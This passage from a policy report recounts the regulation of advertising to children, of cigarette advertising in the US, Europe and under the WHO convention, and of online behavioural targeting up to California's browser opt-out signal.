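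The local figures suggest that much of this difficulty came from the age limit, although they cover different commercials, so the two columns are not directly comparable. A ban that applied when children under twelve made up half the audience would have removed nearly a quarter of those children's exposure to local advertising, but only 2.3% of everyone else's. The staff could not justify a ban on all advertising for that wider age group, because most children of nine or ten understand what a commercial is. The FTC's evidence of misunderstanding was strongest for the youngest children, but it was also hardest to find programmes that only they watched.

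Other definitions worked no better. The programme most popular with young children was *I Love Lucy*, a sitcom made for adults. A rule against advertisements "aimed at" young children would have needed a test of aim, and the staff could not decide whether to judge this by the advertiser's intention or the advertisement's effect. They also found that the same advertisements appealed to younger and older children. Broadcasters pointed out that a ban based on audience share would take money from the programmes that were best at attracting small children.

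On sugar, the staff could not show that commercials changed what children believed about nutrition, and they had little proof that commercials made children eat more sugar. Dentists also disagreed about how to measure a food's contribution to tooth decay. Decay depends on how long food sticks to the teeth as well as how much sugar it contains, so a rule based on the science might have banned advertisements for raisins and allowed them for soda.

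The FTC closed the proceeding in September 1981. According to GAO's *Impact Of Congressional Review On Federal Trade Commission Decisionmaking And Rulemaking Processes* (1982), a study by Congress's auditors, the commissioners doubted that they could settle the facts and did not want to spend more money trying. They also doubted that they could find a remedy they could justify, even if they settled the facts.

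### What Congress passed in 1990

Campaigners could still turn to the FCC, which had urged stations in 1974 to serve children better and set up a task force in 1977 to see whether they did. But the FCC moved slowly. Heard (1982), in *Agency Urged To Regulate Children's TV*, reported that Peggy Charren, the president of Action for Children's Television, complained of "backsliding" by the networks. The next year, Education Week (1983) reported that the FCC's chairman had promised a hearing and a decision by the end of August. In 1984 the FCC dropped its limits on advertising time, including those for children's programmes.

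By 1989 a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives was holding hearings on a bill to make the FCC reinstate limits on advertising during children's programmes. The Children's Television Act became law in October 1990 without President Bush's signature. It limits advertising in programmes for children of twelve and under to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The FCC must check compliance when it renews a station's licence, according to *Children's Television Act of 1990* (1992).

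These binding limits restrict the quantity of advertising, regardless of whether children understand what they are watching. They were not strict by the industry's own standards. In 1976 the broadcasters' voluntary code, since abandoned, allowed 9.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, and those totals included some material besides advertising.

FTC staff found that children saw fewer paid television advertisements in 2004 than in 1977, but more promotions for other programmes. In 2004 a child aged two to eleven still saw about 25,600 television advertisements of all kinds. The Act may have contributed to the fall in paid advertising, but children had also moved to cable channels, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

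### Places that did restrict it

Quebec's ban took effect on 30 April 1980, four weeks before Carter signed the law that crippled KidVid. The province's Consumer Protection Act prohibits commercial advertising directed at anyone under thirteen, in any medium. Courts decide whether an advertisement is directed at children by considering what the product is for, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears. The statute does not set a threshold for the share of children in the audience, and advertisers can still sell toys by addressing parents.

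A toy company, Irwin Toy, challenged Quebec's ban as a violation of free expression, and in 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two. The majority relied on the FTC's 1981 staff report, which came from the failed American attempt at a ban, to conclude that television advertising to young children is "per se manipulative". They admitted that the evidence was much stronger for children of six and under than for those of seven to twelve. But they held that a legislature protecting a vulnerable group may make a reasonable judgement about where to draw the line and need not choose the least ambitious measure. An American court applying the *Central Hudson* test would probably have required more justification.

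Two studies have tried to measure the effect of Quebec's ban. In 1990 Marvin Goldberg compared English-speaking children in Montreal, who watched American channels that the ban could not reach, with French-speaking children, who mostly did not. The English-speaking children recognised more toys and had more children's cereals at home. In 2011 Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis used household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992 and estimated that the ban cut the likelihood of buying fast food in a given week by 13%. They compared French-speaking and English-speaking households, with and without children, to allow for the possibility that the two groups eat differently. This is decent evidence that such a ban can change what families buy, but it did not exist in 1981, when the Federal Trade Commission ended its rulemaking on children's advertising.

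Sweden has banned television advertising aimed at children under twelve since it first allowed commercials on its own airwaves in the early 1990s. In 1997, the European Court of Justice ruled in the *De Agostini* case that Sweden could not apply the ban to broadcasts from other member states. The case concerned a children's dinosaur magazine advertised on a satellite channel broadcasting from Britain. Competitors could therefore avoid the ban, which still applied to Swedish channels, by broadcasting from Britain.

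British restrictions that took effect on 5 January 2026 keep advertisements for less healthy food and drink off television and on-demand services between 5.30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and ban paid advertisements for those products online at all hours. The rules apply regardless of what children understand. Regulators don't need to count child viewers, because the television and on-demand restrictions apply at fixed hours. They also don't need to show that a product causes tooth decay, because the rules cover any product that belongs to one of 13 listed categories and fails a nutrient score the government had already developed. Adults see fewer of these advertisements too. Parliament passed the law in 2022, but governments repeatedly postponed it. They also exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees and brand advertising that shows no identifiable product, so a hamburger chain can still promote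 its name before 9 p.m.

### Weighing the explanations

Weak evidence explains why the sugar measures ended. MacLeod and colleagues stress that after three years of hearings the record did not link television viewing to tooth decay, so the FTC could not say that a ban would reduce it. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine did find strong evidence that television advertising affects the food preferences of children aged two to eleven and, in the short term, what they eat. But weak evidence does not explain why the ban for the youngest children failed, since the FTC staff accepted the factual basis for that ban.

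**The lack of a workable remedy** explains the failure to pass a ban, at least for an agency in the FTC's position. Beales treats the audience figures as close to decisive, and they are hard to argue with if the rule must protect only children who do not understand advertising. Quebec's legislature avoided the problem by protecting everyone under thirteen, and Britain's by restricting a product instead of protecting an age group. The FTC could not easily do either, because it had to tie each restriction to deception or unfairness, and after 1980 to deception alone. Westen privately thought that the FCC could have required stations to carry children's programmes without advertising, but the FTC had no power to order that.

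**Agency overreach** is the explanation on which the FTC's friends and critics come closest to agreeing. Westen thinks the agency was wrong to put all the measures in one proceeding, because that united every possible opponent. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation*, Pertschuk (1982), the former chairman and by then an ordinary commissioner, told advertisers that President Reagan's appointees had the same sense of mission he had once brought to the agency, and that it might prove fatal to them too.

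Narrower action against advertising to children has survived. The FTC stopped a commercial that showed a ballerina doll pirouetting unaided, which the real doll could not do. In the 1990s, with a mandate from Congress, the agency banned the advertising of most premium-rate telephone numbers to children under twelve. Beales argues that these efforts succeeded because parents could not have prevented the harm themselves, whereas they can refuse to buy a cereal. Westen replies that this reasoning makes it acceptable to deceive any child who has a parent, and asks why companies spend billions advertising to children if parents make the decisions.

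**Industry power** is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Westen says the proceeding ended mainly for political reasons, and Pertschuk agreed. MacLeod and colleagues reply that the 1981 report rests on evidence and never mentions politics, although they accept that political pressure made the staff more careful. GAO found that the new congressional veto had not influenced the decision, but it examined only the veto, not the shutdown or the agency's loss of its unfairness authority. The timing favours Westen's account, because Congress had removed the agency's broadest legal power ten months before the staff reported that a ban would not work.

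Lobbying did not always stop a rule, however. Funeral directors fought the FTC in the same years and persuaded Congress to limit what it could require of them, but the agency still approved a funeral rule in 1982. That rule mostly required them to disclose prices and stop misleading customers. A four-year-old could not use such disclosures the way a bereaved adult can. Without the lobbying, the FTC might have kept its powers and tried again with a smaller proposal on children's advertising. It would still have had trouble writing a ban for children of six and under that covered any program besides *Captain Kangaroo*.

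Although the KidVid proceeding has ended, the 1980 Act still bars the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a substantially similar rule on children's advertising, however strong the evidence of harm has become.

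## Why did it take decades to restrict cigarette advertising?

Regulators had a much stronger case against cigarettes than against sugared cereal. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Yet cigarette commercials stayed on American television for seven more years, and R.J. Reynolds used a cartoon camel to advertise cigarettes until 1997.

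Part of the explanation is that the 1964 Surgeon General's report established that smoking kills but not that advertising makes people smoke. Tobacco companies said their advertisements only persuaded smokers to switch brands. Regulators could ignore that argument when they proposed health warnings, because a dangerous product justifies a warning whatever led people to buy it. But they had to answer it if they wanted to ban the advertisements, at least after the Supreme Court began to protect advertising in 1976. Congress was also an obstacle because it twice replaced an agency's plan with its own law and limited what agencies or states could do next.

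### A warning on the pack but not in the advertisement

The Surgeon General's committee included only people who had taken no previous stand on tobacco. It worked with more than 150 consultants to review over 7,000 scientific articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Surgeon General Luther Terry released the committee's report on a Saturday to limit its effect on the stock market and get the most coverage in the Sunday papers.

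The FTC proposed a rule seven days later. The final version, in July 1964, required every pack and every advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". The agency argued that selling cigarettes without mentioning the danger was unfair and deceptive. It therefore needed evidence that cigarettes were dangerous, which it had, but not evidence about the power of advertising.

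The rule never took effect. As MacLeod and colleagues recount, Congress asked the FTC to wait and then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The Act required a warning only on packs: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The warning mentioned neither cancer nor death. Congress also barred any requirement for a health statement in cigarette advertising until July 1969. This took away the remedy the FTC wanted most, though it could still sue over false claims. Congress did not require packs to mention lung cancer until 1984, when it ordered four rotating warnings.

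### Making stations carry the other side

The FCC found a way around the 1965 Act. In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, asked the New York station WCBS-TV for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He relied on the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and give each side fair coverage. Although the commercials did not discuss health, Banzhaf argued that they took a side by presenting smoking as manly and part of a full life.

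WCBS replied that it had covered the health question in its news programmes and had recently broadcast five free announcements from the American Cancer Society. Banzhaf pointed out that the station was showing five to ten minutes of cigarette commercials every day. In June 1967 the FCC sided with him, and in September it confirmed its decision in *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967). Stations that carried cigarette commercials had to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. The FCC refused to require equal time and let each station choose the messages and the schedule. It could consider a station's record when the licence came up for renewal.

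Broadcasters and tobacco companies objected that the FCC could not logically confine the ruling to cigarettes. In *John F. Banzhaf, III v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit answered that cigarettes were different because they threatened life itself, did so in normal use, and endangered a large part of the population rather than an unusually susceptible few. The FCC had also relied on findings that the Surgeon General's committee had made and Congress had already acted on, rather than on its own scientific judgment. The court stressed that it was not giving the FCC general permission to search for unhealthy broadcasts.

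The court did not require proof that the commercials created smokers. It reasoned that someone who hears "a hundred 'yeses' for each 'no'" is not adequately informed when the odds point the other way. It also thought the FCC's remedy was easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than a ban, because the remedy added speech rather than removing it.

### Why the industry gave up television

In February 1969, with the 1965 Act's limits about to expire, the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials. According to its notice, *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969), the industry spent $244.4 million on broadcast advertising in 1967, more than three-quarters of its advertising budget. Children aged 2 to 11 accounted for about 13% of all viewings of the commercials and teenagers for another 10%.

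The FCC had thin evidence that cigarette commercials caused smoking. Its notice quoted a book by Senator Warren Magnuson and Jean Carper, which admitted that "we simply do not know" how much television advertising contributes to a decision to smoke. The FCC relied on inference instead, arguing that companies would not spend so much year after year for nothing. But a company could have good reason to spend that much to take customers from a rival, which is what the industry said it was doing.

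In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the cigarette companies were willing to stop advertising on television and radio. They wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that they could agree to do it together. Judge Skelly Wright explained their reasons in his 1971 dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

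Suppose two companies sell all the cigarettes in a country and each spends $100 million a year on commercials. If one stops, it loses customers to the other. If both stop, each keeps roughly the same customers and saves $100 million. The real cigarette industry expected to save about $250 million a year by ending its commercials. Ending them would also remove most of the free antismoking messages that the fairness doctrine required stations to broadcast in response.

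Congress turned the offer into law, and President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act in April 1970. It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television after 1 January 1971. It also strengthened the health warning on packs, delayed the FTC's plan to require warnings in advertisements, and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds.

Six radio companies sued, but no cigarette manufacturer joined them. The court upheld the ban two to one. The majority held that Congress needed only a rational basis for treating broadcasting differently from print, and that the number of young people commercials reached provided one. It cited Cullman's own testimony that print "appeals to a more adult person". The broadcasters complained that much of the advertising money had already moved to newspapers and magazines, and the majority replied that Congress need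 not deal with every evil at once. Because the case came before 1976, the government never had to show that the ban would reduce smoking.

Companies saved less than the example suggests, because they could still compete through other advertising and promotion. By the FTC's count, spending on cigarette advertising and promotion fell from about $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971, but it had passed its 1970 level by 1975. The FTC got health warnings into print advertisements and onto billboards in 1972, eight years after it first tried.

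### What happened when the counter-messages left

Wright argued in his dissent that the ban had helped the industry, because the anti-smoking messages had produced the first sustained fall in smoking for years and smoking rose again once they were gone. His consumption figures look persuasive at first.

| Year | US consumption, billions of cigarettes | On radio and television |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 549.2 | Commercials |
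| 1968 | 545.7 | Commercials, with counter-messages becoming common late in the year |
| 1969 | 528.9 | Commercials and counter-messages |
| 1970 | 536.4 | Commercials and counter-messages |
| 1971 | 546.0 (projected) | No commercials, few counter-messages |

But Wright dated the ban a year too early, writing that the commercials and most of the replies left the air in January 1970. Both were still being broadcast during the 1970 rise. Only the 1971 figure fits his account, and it was a projection. According to the Agriculture Department report he cited, consumption per person had fallen for four years, so the fall began before most viewers saw a reply and continued through 1970.

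Better evidence for his view came from economists who separated the effects statistically. James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the fairness-doctrine messages had reduced smoking per person several times as much as the commercials had raised it. The estimate depends on separating the effect of the messages from that of years of alarming health news, which is hard with only a few years of national data. Still, it is reasonable to think the counter-messages worked. After the ban, health groups had to buy airtime or persuade stations to donate it. The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987.

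### Joe Camel and the missing proof

Over the next two decades the industry sold cigarettes through magazines, billboards, sponsored sport and branded merchandise. In 1987 R.J. Reynolds began advertising Camel in America with a cartoon character, Old Joe, later known as Joe Camel. In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published studies of how well children knew the character.

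*Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years* (Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues, 1991) tested whether 229 preschool children in Georgia could match 22 logos with pictures of 12 products. Old Joe, Camel's cartoon mascot, was matched with a cigarette by 91% of six-year-olds and about 30% of three-year-olds. Education Week reported that the six-year-olds were as likely to recognise him as the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse logo. A spokesman for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, replied, "We don't want kids for customers".

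Children can recognise a logo without wanting the product. A six-year-old may recognise a car company's logo, for example. *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category* (1995) found that older children recognised more characters and generally liked the products more, but did not like cigarettes more.

The second 1991 study, *RJR Nabisco's cartoon camel promotes camel cigarettes to children*, came closer to measuring sales. Joseph DiFranza and colleagues compared high-school students in five regions with adults in Massachusetts, and estimated that Camel's share of smokers under 18 had risen from 0.5% to nearly 33%. That was much too high for the country as a whole. Federal surveys put Camel's share of teenage smokers at about 8% in 1989 and 13% in 1993, still a large increase in four years. Reynolds later claimed a share of only 3.1%, according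 to the Los Angeles Times' *'Joe Camel' Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*.

Even a large rise in Camel's share would not show whether the campaign recruited smokers, because a teenager who chose Camel instead of Marlboro might have smoked anyway. This was the FTC's central legal problem, since its unfairness test requires an injury, which in this case was smoking.

The FTC closed its first investigation of the Joe Camel campaign in 1994 without bringing a case. Three commissioners wrote that the campaign might intuitively seem to lead children to smoke, but "the evidence to support that intuition is not there". In May 1997, after requests from members of Congress, the agency voted three to two to bring a case. Its complaint, *In the Matter of R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1997), alleged that the campaign had induced many children to start or continue smoking, and that Camel's share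 of smokers under 18 had become larger than its share of adult smokers.

The agency's membership had changed along with its evidence. Of the three commissioners who signed the 1994 statement, one had left and the other two dissented. One of the dissenters wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga in R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* that she had read the new material and that it did not strengthen the case. No judge ever ruled on the dispute. Reynolds retired Joe Camel in July 1997, and the FTC dropped the complaint in early 1999, after the company had agreed in a separate settlement to stop using cartoons.

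### What the companies' own files changed

Much of the new material came from inside the tobacco companies. In 1994 newspapers and Congress obtained copies that a former paralegal had made of Brown & Williamson files. Lawsuits by the states, above all Minnesota's, then forced the companies to hand over millions of pages.

Internal documents from the tobacco company Reynolds made it hard to believe the claim that cigarette advertising was meant only to get adult smokers to switch brands. In 1973 Claude Teague, a Reynolds research executive, wrote that the company had to win a share of the youth market to survive in the long term, and discussed what might attract "pre-smokers". The FTC's 1997 complaint alleged that Reynolds had identified a need to attract "presmokers" and "learning" smokers, and that by 1984 some employees were recommending a formal programme to win "first usual brand" smokers,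 people choosing their first regular brand. Other Reynolds documents defined the target as adults aged 18 to 24, and the company relied on that definition. But most smokers start before 18, so a campaign aimed at people choosing a first brand was bound to reach many children.

The documents showed what the companies wanted and what they expected advertising to do, but not what effect it had. Executives can be wrong about a campaign's power, as James Vicary's clients may have been. This explains how Azcuenaga could consider the alleged conduct serious and still vote against the case.

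The companies' internal research mattered more in cases about what they knew or intended. States accused the companies of deceiving the public about the risks of smoking, and this research was the best evidence of what they had known. In a separate federal fraud case, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had lied for decades about health and nicotine and had marketed to young people while denying it. She ordered them to publish corrections. After eleven years of appeals over the wording, the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017, at the companies' expense. Most of the free anti-smoking messages on American television had ended 46 years earlier.

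### The FDA's defeat in 2000

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the documents to claim authority to regulate cigarettes, which it had long said it lacked. Under its statute, a product is a drug or a device if its maker intends it to affect the body. The agency used company research on nicotine to argue that cigarettes met that definition. Its 1996 rule would have limited much tobacco advertising to black text on a white background, kept billboards away from schools and banned branded sponsorship.

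Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. In 2000 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the FDA had no jurisdiction over tobacco. It reasoned that if the FDA had jurisdiction, its duty to ensure that drugs and devices are safe would require it to ban cigarettes, which Congress plainly did not want. The Court also inferred from the tobacco laws Congress had passed since 1965, beginning with its response to the FTC's warning rule, that Congress had not left regulating cigarettes to the FDA.

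### Restriction by contract

By then most states had obtained restrictions without a new statute. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also agreed to give up cartoons, billboards, advertising on public transport, most branded merchandise, and any targeting of young people. Because the companies accepted these limits by contract, the states did not have to defend them under the First Amendment. The states' bargaining power came from the lawsuits, and indirectly from the internal files.

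Companies soon spent the money elsewhere. In October 2000, the federal Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health heard that they had moved resources from billboards to displays and promotions in shops. Evidence from Massachusetts showed that cigarette advertising had also increased in magazines, particularly those with many young readers.

Massachusetts tried to go further by banning outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and advertisements placed lower than five feet from the floor in shops near them. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down nearly all of these advertising rules. The rules on outdoor cigarette advertising fell because the 1969 Act barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. The industry had won that clause three decades earlier, in the same law that took its commercials off the air.

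The Court judged the rules on cigars and smokeless tobacco under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech. It accepted that Massachusetts had enough evidence linking advertising with underage use to restrict outdoor advertising, but found the restriction too broad. The 1,000-foot zones around schools and playgrounds would have covered about 90% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield, leaving sellers few places to address adults. The five-foot rule failed partly because children could look up and see advertisements placed higher. The states had largely won the argument about whether advertising affects young people, but they still had to write restrictions narrow enough to let sellers reach adults.

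### The 2009 Act and its missing pictures

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA the authority over tobacco that the Supreme Court had denied it. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act required the agency to reissue most of its 1996 rule, restricted descriptions such as "light" and "mild", and let states limit the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content. A federal appeals court upheld most of the marketing provisions in 2012. It struck down the requirement for black text on a white background because this also banned colours and images that had no special appeal to children.

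The Act also required nine new warnings with colour pictures of the effects of smoking. No American pack carries them yet. The FDA issued its first version in 2011, but the D.C. Circuit struck it down the next year because it found no evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. The agency itself had estimated that they would lower the smoking rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

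The FDA then changed its argument, justifying its second version of the warnings, in 2020, as a way to improve public understanding of the risks. It could support this aim with experiments on what people learned. The FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* called for pictures that would cover the top half of the front and back of each pack and at least a fifth of each advertisement, and would show lesser-known harms such as cataracts and type 2 diabetes. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that these warnings were consistent with the First Amendment, applying the more lenient test for laws that require sellers to disclose facts.

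The companies continued to challenge the rule on other grounds. In August 2025 a federal judge in Georgia struck it down because the FDA had not disclosed all the raw data behind it (Tobacco Reporter, *Georgia Judge Vacates FDA Graphic Cigarette Warning Rule*). On 18 August 2026, in a separate case, the Fifth Circuit kept the rule on hold. Congress had listed nine warnings, but the FDA had written eleven and kept only two of the originals. The judges held that the FDA's power to "adjust" the text did not include a power to invent new warnings (Regulatory Oversight, *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule*, 2026).

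The Georgia case is on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. In the meantime, packs carry the warnings that Congress wrote in 1984. The FDA lost in Texas because it had departed from the statute and in Georgia because of how it had consulted the public. Doubts about smoking, or even about whether the pictures work, have played no part in this delay.

### Europe and the WHO convention

European countries were less worried about protecting advertising, but the European Union had limited authority to restrict it. The EU banned tobacco commercials on television in 1989, in the same directive that banned subliminal techniques. In 1998 it adopted a directive against nearly all other tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged the 1998 directive, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in October 2000 because the EU had no power to harmonise national laws to protect health. The EU could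 remove barriers to trade between member states, but banning cigarette posters or brand names on hotel ashtrays did not make that trade easier.

The replacement directive, adopted in 2003, covered only newspapers and magazines, radio, the internet, and sponsorship of international events, all of which cross borders. Germany sued again and lost in 2006. The directive left posters and cinema advertising to national governments, and Germany allowed cigarette billboards until the end of 2021.

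The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, also adopted in 2003, goes further. Under Article 13, each party must introduce a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of joining. A country whose constitution does not permit a full ban must restrict advertising as far as the constitution allows. More than 180 parties have joined. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

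### Do bans reduce smoking?

Article 13 requires a comprehensive ban because of evidence that partial bans do little. In the best-known study, published in 2000, the economists Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka compared 22 high-income countries from 1970 to 1992 and found that comprehensive bans reduced tobacco consumption by about 6%, while limited bans had little or no effect. In the study's 1999 working paper, *Tobacco Advertising*, they predicted that the EU's 1998 directive would cut consumption by about 6.9%. They expected the American settlement's ban on outdoor advertising to have little effect, and its $1.5 billion for public education to cut consumption by about 2%. Nobody could test the European prediction, because the Court annulled the directive first.

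One explanation for the difference between partial and full bans is that when a government bans advertising in one or two media, the industry "will simply shift its advertising expenditures" (Saffer, quoted in WHO 2017). In 1969, the FCC cited Britain as an example. After Britain took cigarette commercials off television, companies moved their money to the press and spent more on television advertising for cigars.

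Saffer also had an explanation for the many studies that found no link between advertising and smoking. Most of them compared national spending from year to year. Where every smoker already sees thousands of advertisements, another $10 million changes almost nothing, so ordinary changes in spending will seem to have no effect. A ban on all advertising has a much larger effect, which is easier to detect.

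The main criticism of the evidence that advertising bans reduce smoking is that countries where smoking is already unpopular are more likely to pass them, so falling consumption may lead to a ban instead of following from it. Countries that ban advertising also tend to raise taxes and restrict smoking in public places. In 2003 the economist Jon Nelson reanalysed data from high-income countries, allowing for these problems and for a general shift away from smoking in the 1980s, and found no effect from bans. Lancaster and Lancaster's *The Economics of Tobacco Advertising* describes the industry's older claim that advertising influences only the choice of brand, which is a separate question from the effect of bans.

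Later studies have mostly contradicted the critics. *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption* extended the comparison to 30 developing countries and found that bans reduced consumption there too. This result is easier to interpret because many of those countries had not yet seen the long decline in smoking that complicates the European data. It could still partly reflect differences between governments that choose to pass bans and those that don't.

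Research that follows individual teenagers avoids some of these difficulties. A 2011 Cochrane review gathered 19 studies that had tracked non-smoking adolescents over time. In 18 of them, those who were more aware of tobacco advertising, or liked it more, were more likely to smoke later. Teenagers who are already drawn to smoking may pay more attention to the advertisements, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, which nobody could ethically run. But it contradicts the claim that advertising reaches only people who already smoke. The US National Cancer Institute weighed the different kinds of study together and concluded in 2008, 44 years after the Surgeon General's report, that tobacco advertising and promotion cause more tobacco use.

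The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If a comprehensive ban cuts cigarette consumption by 6%, as Saffer and Chaloupka estimate, it does about as much as a 15% price rise, on the usual estimate that a 10% price rise in a rich country cuts consumption by 4%.

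## Why was behavioural targeting regulated mainly through data protection law?

It took decades to establish that cigarette advertising makes people smoke. Regulators of behavioural targeting, which uses records of what a person has done to choose the advertisements they see, mostly asked whether companies had permission to collect and use those records, rather than what effect the advertisements had. In the European Union this approach led to binding rules and large fines. In the United States it led to a binding federal rule for children, while voluntary codes covered adults until some states passed their own laws.

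### From a flight search to an advertisement

The FTC staff report *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) gives this example of behavioural targeting. Somebody searches a travel website for flights to New York but buys nothing. Later, the same person reads about the Washington Nationals, a baseball team, on a newspaper's website and sees an airline's advertisement for flights from Washington to New York.

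Tracking starts when the travel website lets an advertising company place a cookie, a small text file, in the person's browser. The newspaper works with the same company, which can therefore read its cookie there and recognise the browser. Browsers do not let one company read another's cookies, but two companies can get round this by having the browser pass the first company's identifier to the second. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) cites an estimate that 53 firms observe more than 91% of people's browsing with the help of such exchanges. Other trackers recognise a device by its features, such as its browser version and screen size, and can find it again after its owner deletes the cookies.

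The company then builds a profile, inferring a person's interests and circumstances from the pages they visit, the searches they make and the places they go. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) gives "recently moved to Hawaii" as an example of a category inferred this way. Companies also guess what people are like from their similarity to others. The American retailer Target worked out which purchases were typical of customers who had told it they were pregnant, then sent booklets about diapers to other customers who bought the same things.

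When the newspaper's page loads, an automated auction begins. Software acting for the newspaper sends a *bid request*, which may include the address of the page, the type of device, and the reader's year of birth, gender, interests and location. Firms bidding on behalf of advertisers receive copies and look for the reader in their own records and in data they have bought. The firm that knows most about the reader can best judge what the reader is worth to an advertiser, so it tends to win.

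The winner's advertisement appears almost as soon as the page does. The winner may also link its own cookie to the auction house's, so that it knows more about the reader next time. The losing bidders have also received the reader's data. The advertiser then records whether the reader clicked or bought something and uses this to adjust later bids.

Most of the money doesn't pass through these open auctions. According to Zard, platforms took more than 80% of the world's online advertising revenue in 2021, and most of that went to Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta. On Facebook, a single company does the tracking, profiling, selling and measuring.

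### The American request for a law

The FTC held a workshop on behavioural targeting, then called online profiling, in November 1999. Eight advertising networks responded by forming the Network Advertising Initiative and writing a code that promised to tell people about profiling and let them opt out. The FTC praised the code in *Online Profiling* (2000) but still asked Congress for a law. Members accounted for over 90% of the industry by revenue, but the code could not bind the rest, companies that joined the market later, or members that dropped out.

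Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented. He saw no market failure, and he objected to regulating a whole industry because of a tenth of it that his colleagues could not identify. Thomas Leary, who supported the report in part, accepted that people should be able to refuse profiling. But he did not think they should have a legal right to the same benefits as people who agreed to it, because they would be getting a free ride. European regulators would face the same issue two decades later.

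Congress passed no legislation. Many advertising networks then went out of business in the dot-com crash, and the issue faded until the market recovered. Online advertising sales rose from $6 billion in 2002 to more than $16.6 billion in 2006, and in 2007 Google announced that it would buy DoubleClick, one of the largest networks. That November, critics at a public FTC meeting said the industry's opt-out system was cumbersome and hard to find.

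The staff's 2009 report set out four principles. Companies should tell people about tracking and let them refuse it. They should store the data securely and keep it no longer than they need. They should ask permission before using data in ways materially different from what they had promised, and before using sensitive data, such as health records, for targeting. The staff applied the principles to data tied to a device even if no name was attached. They excluded advertising based only on the page a person is reading, and advertising by a website to its own visitors.

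The FTC staff chose self-regulation because they thought it could adapt to a changing industry, although they admitted that existing codes had not given people comprehensive or accessible protection. Their principles were not binding. The law firm Proskauer titled its 2009 note on them *FTC Provides Last Clear Chance for Industry to Self-Police*.

In 2010 the industry introduced AdChoices, a small icon on targeted advertisements that leads to an opt-out page. An early check, *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, found that most companies met some of the programme's requirements, but it also found many breaches, usually missing links on the advertisements themselves. Few people used the page. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* examined transactions on an advertising exchange and found that only 0.23% of American advertisement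 views came from people who had opted out.

People say in surveys that they mind being tracked, so that figure may not reflect indifference. Those who opted out tended to be more technically skilled, which suggests that many others did not know how. Advertisers paid 52% less to reach people who had opted out, a loss of about $8.58 in ad spending per person. The websites and exchanges that bore this loss had no reason to make opting out easier.

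The FTC could still sue companies that misled people about tracking. In 2012, for example, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. A company that had made no promises about tracking faced less legal risk.

### A signal that websites could ignore

Privacy groups proposed a "Do Not Track" list in 2007, modelled on the FTC's register of people who do not want telemarketing calls. FTC staff endorsed a browser setting for the same purpose in 2010, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, began drafting a standard in 2011. A browser with the setting switched on would add a short marker to every request it sent, to signal to websites and advertising companies that the user did not want to be tracked.

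According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), all the major browsers offered the Do Not Track setting by then. The difficulty was getting the companies that received the signal to comply. Fielding and Singer (2019), in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final version of the standard, warned that "merely expressing a preference does not imply that all recipients will comply". Microsoft had added to the problem in 2012 by announcing that its new browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default did not show what the user wanted and that they would not honour it. W3C closed the project in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard.

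California has since revived the idea and made it binding. Its privacy statute requires businesses to honour a browser signal telling them not to sell or share a person's data. A 2025 law also requires every browser to offer such a signal by 1 January 2027 (Mahoney, 2026, *California's Opt Me Out Act*). People will still have to find the setting and switch it on.

### The American exception for children

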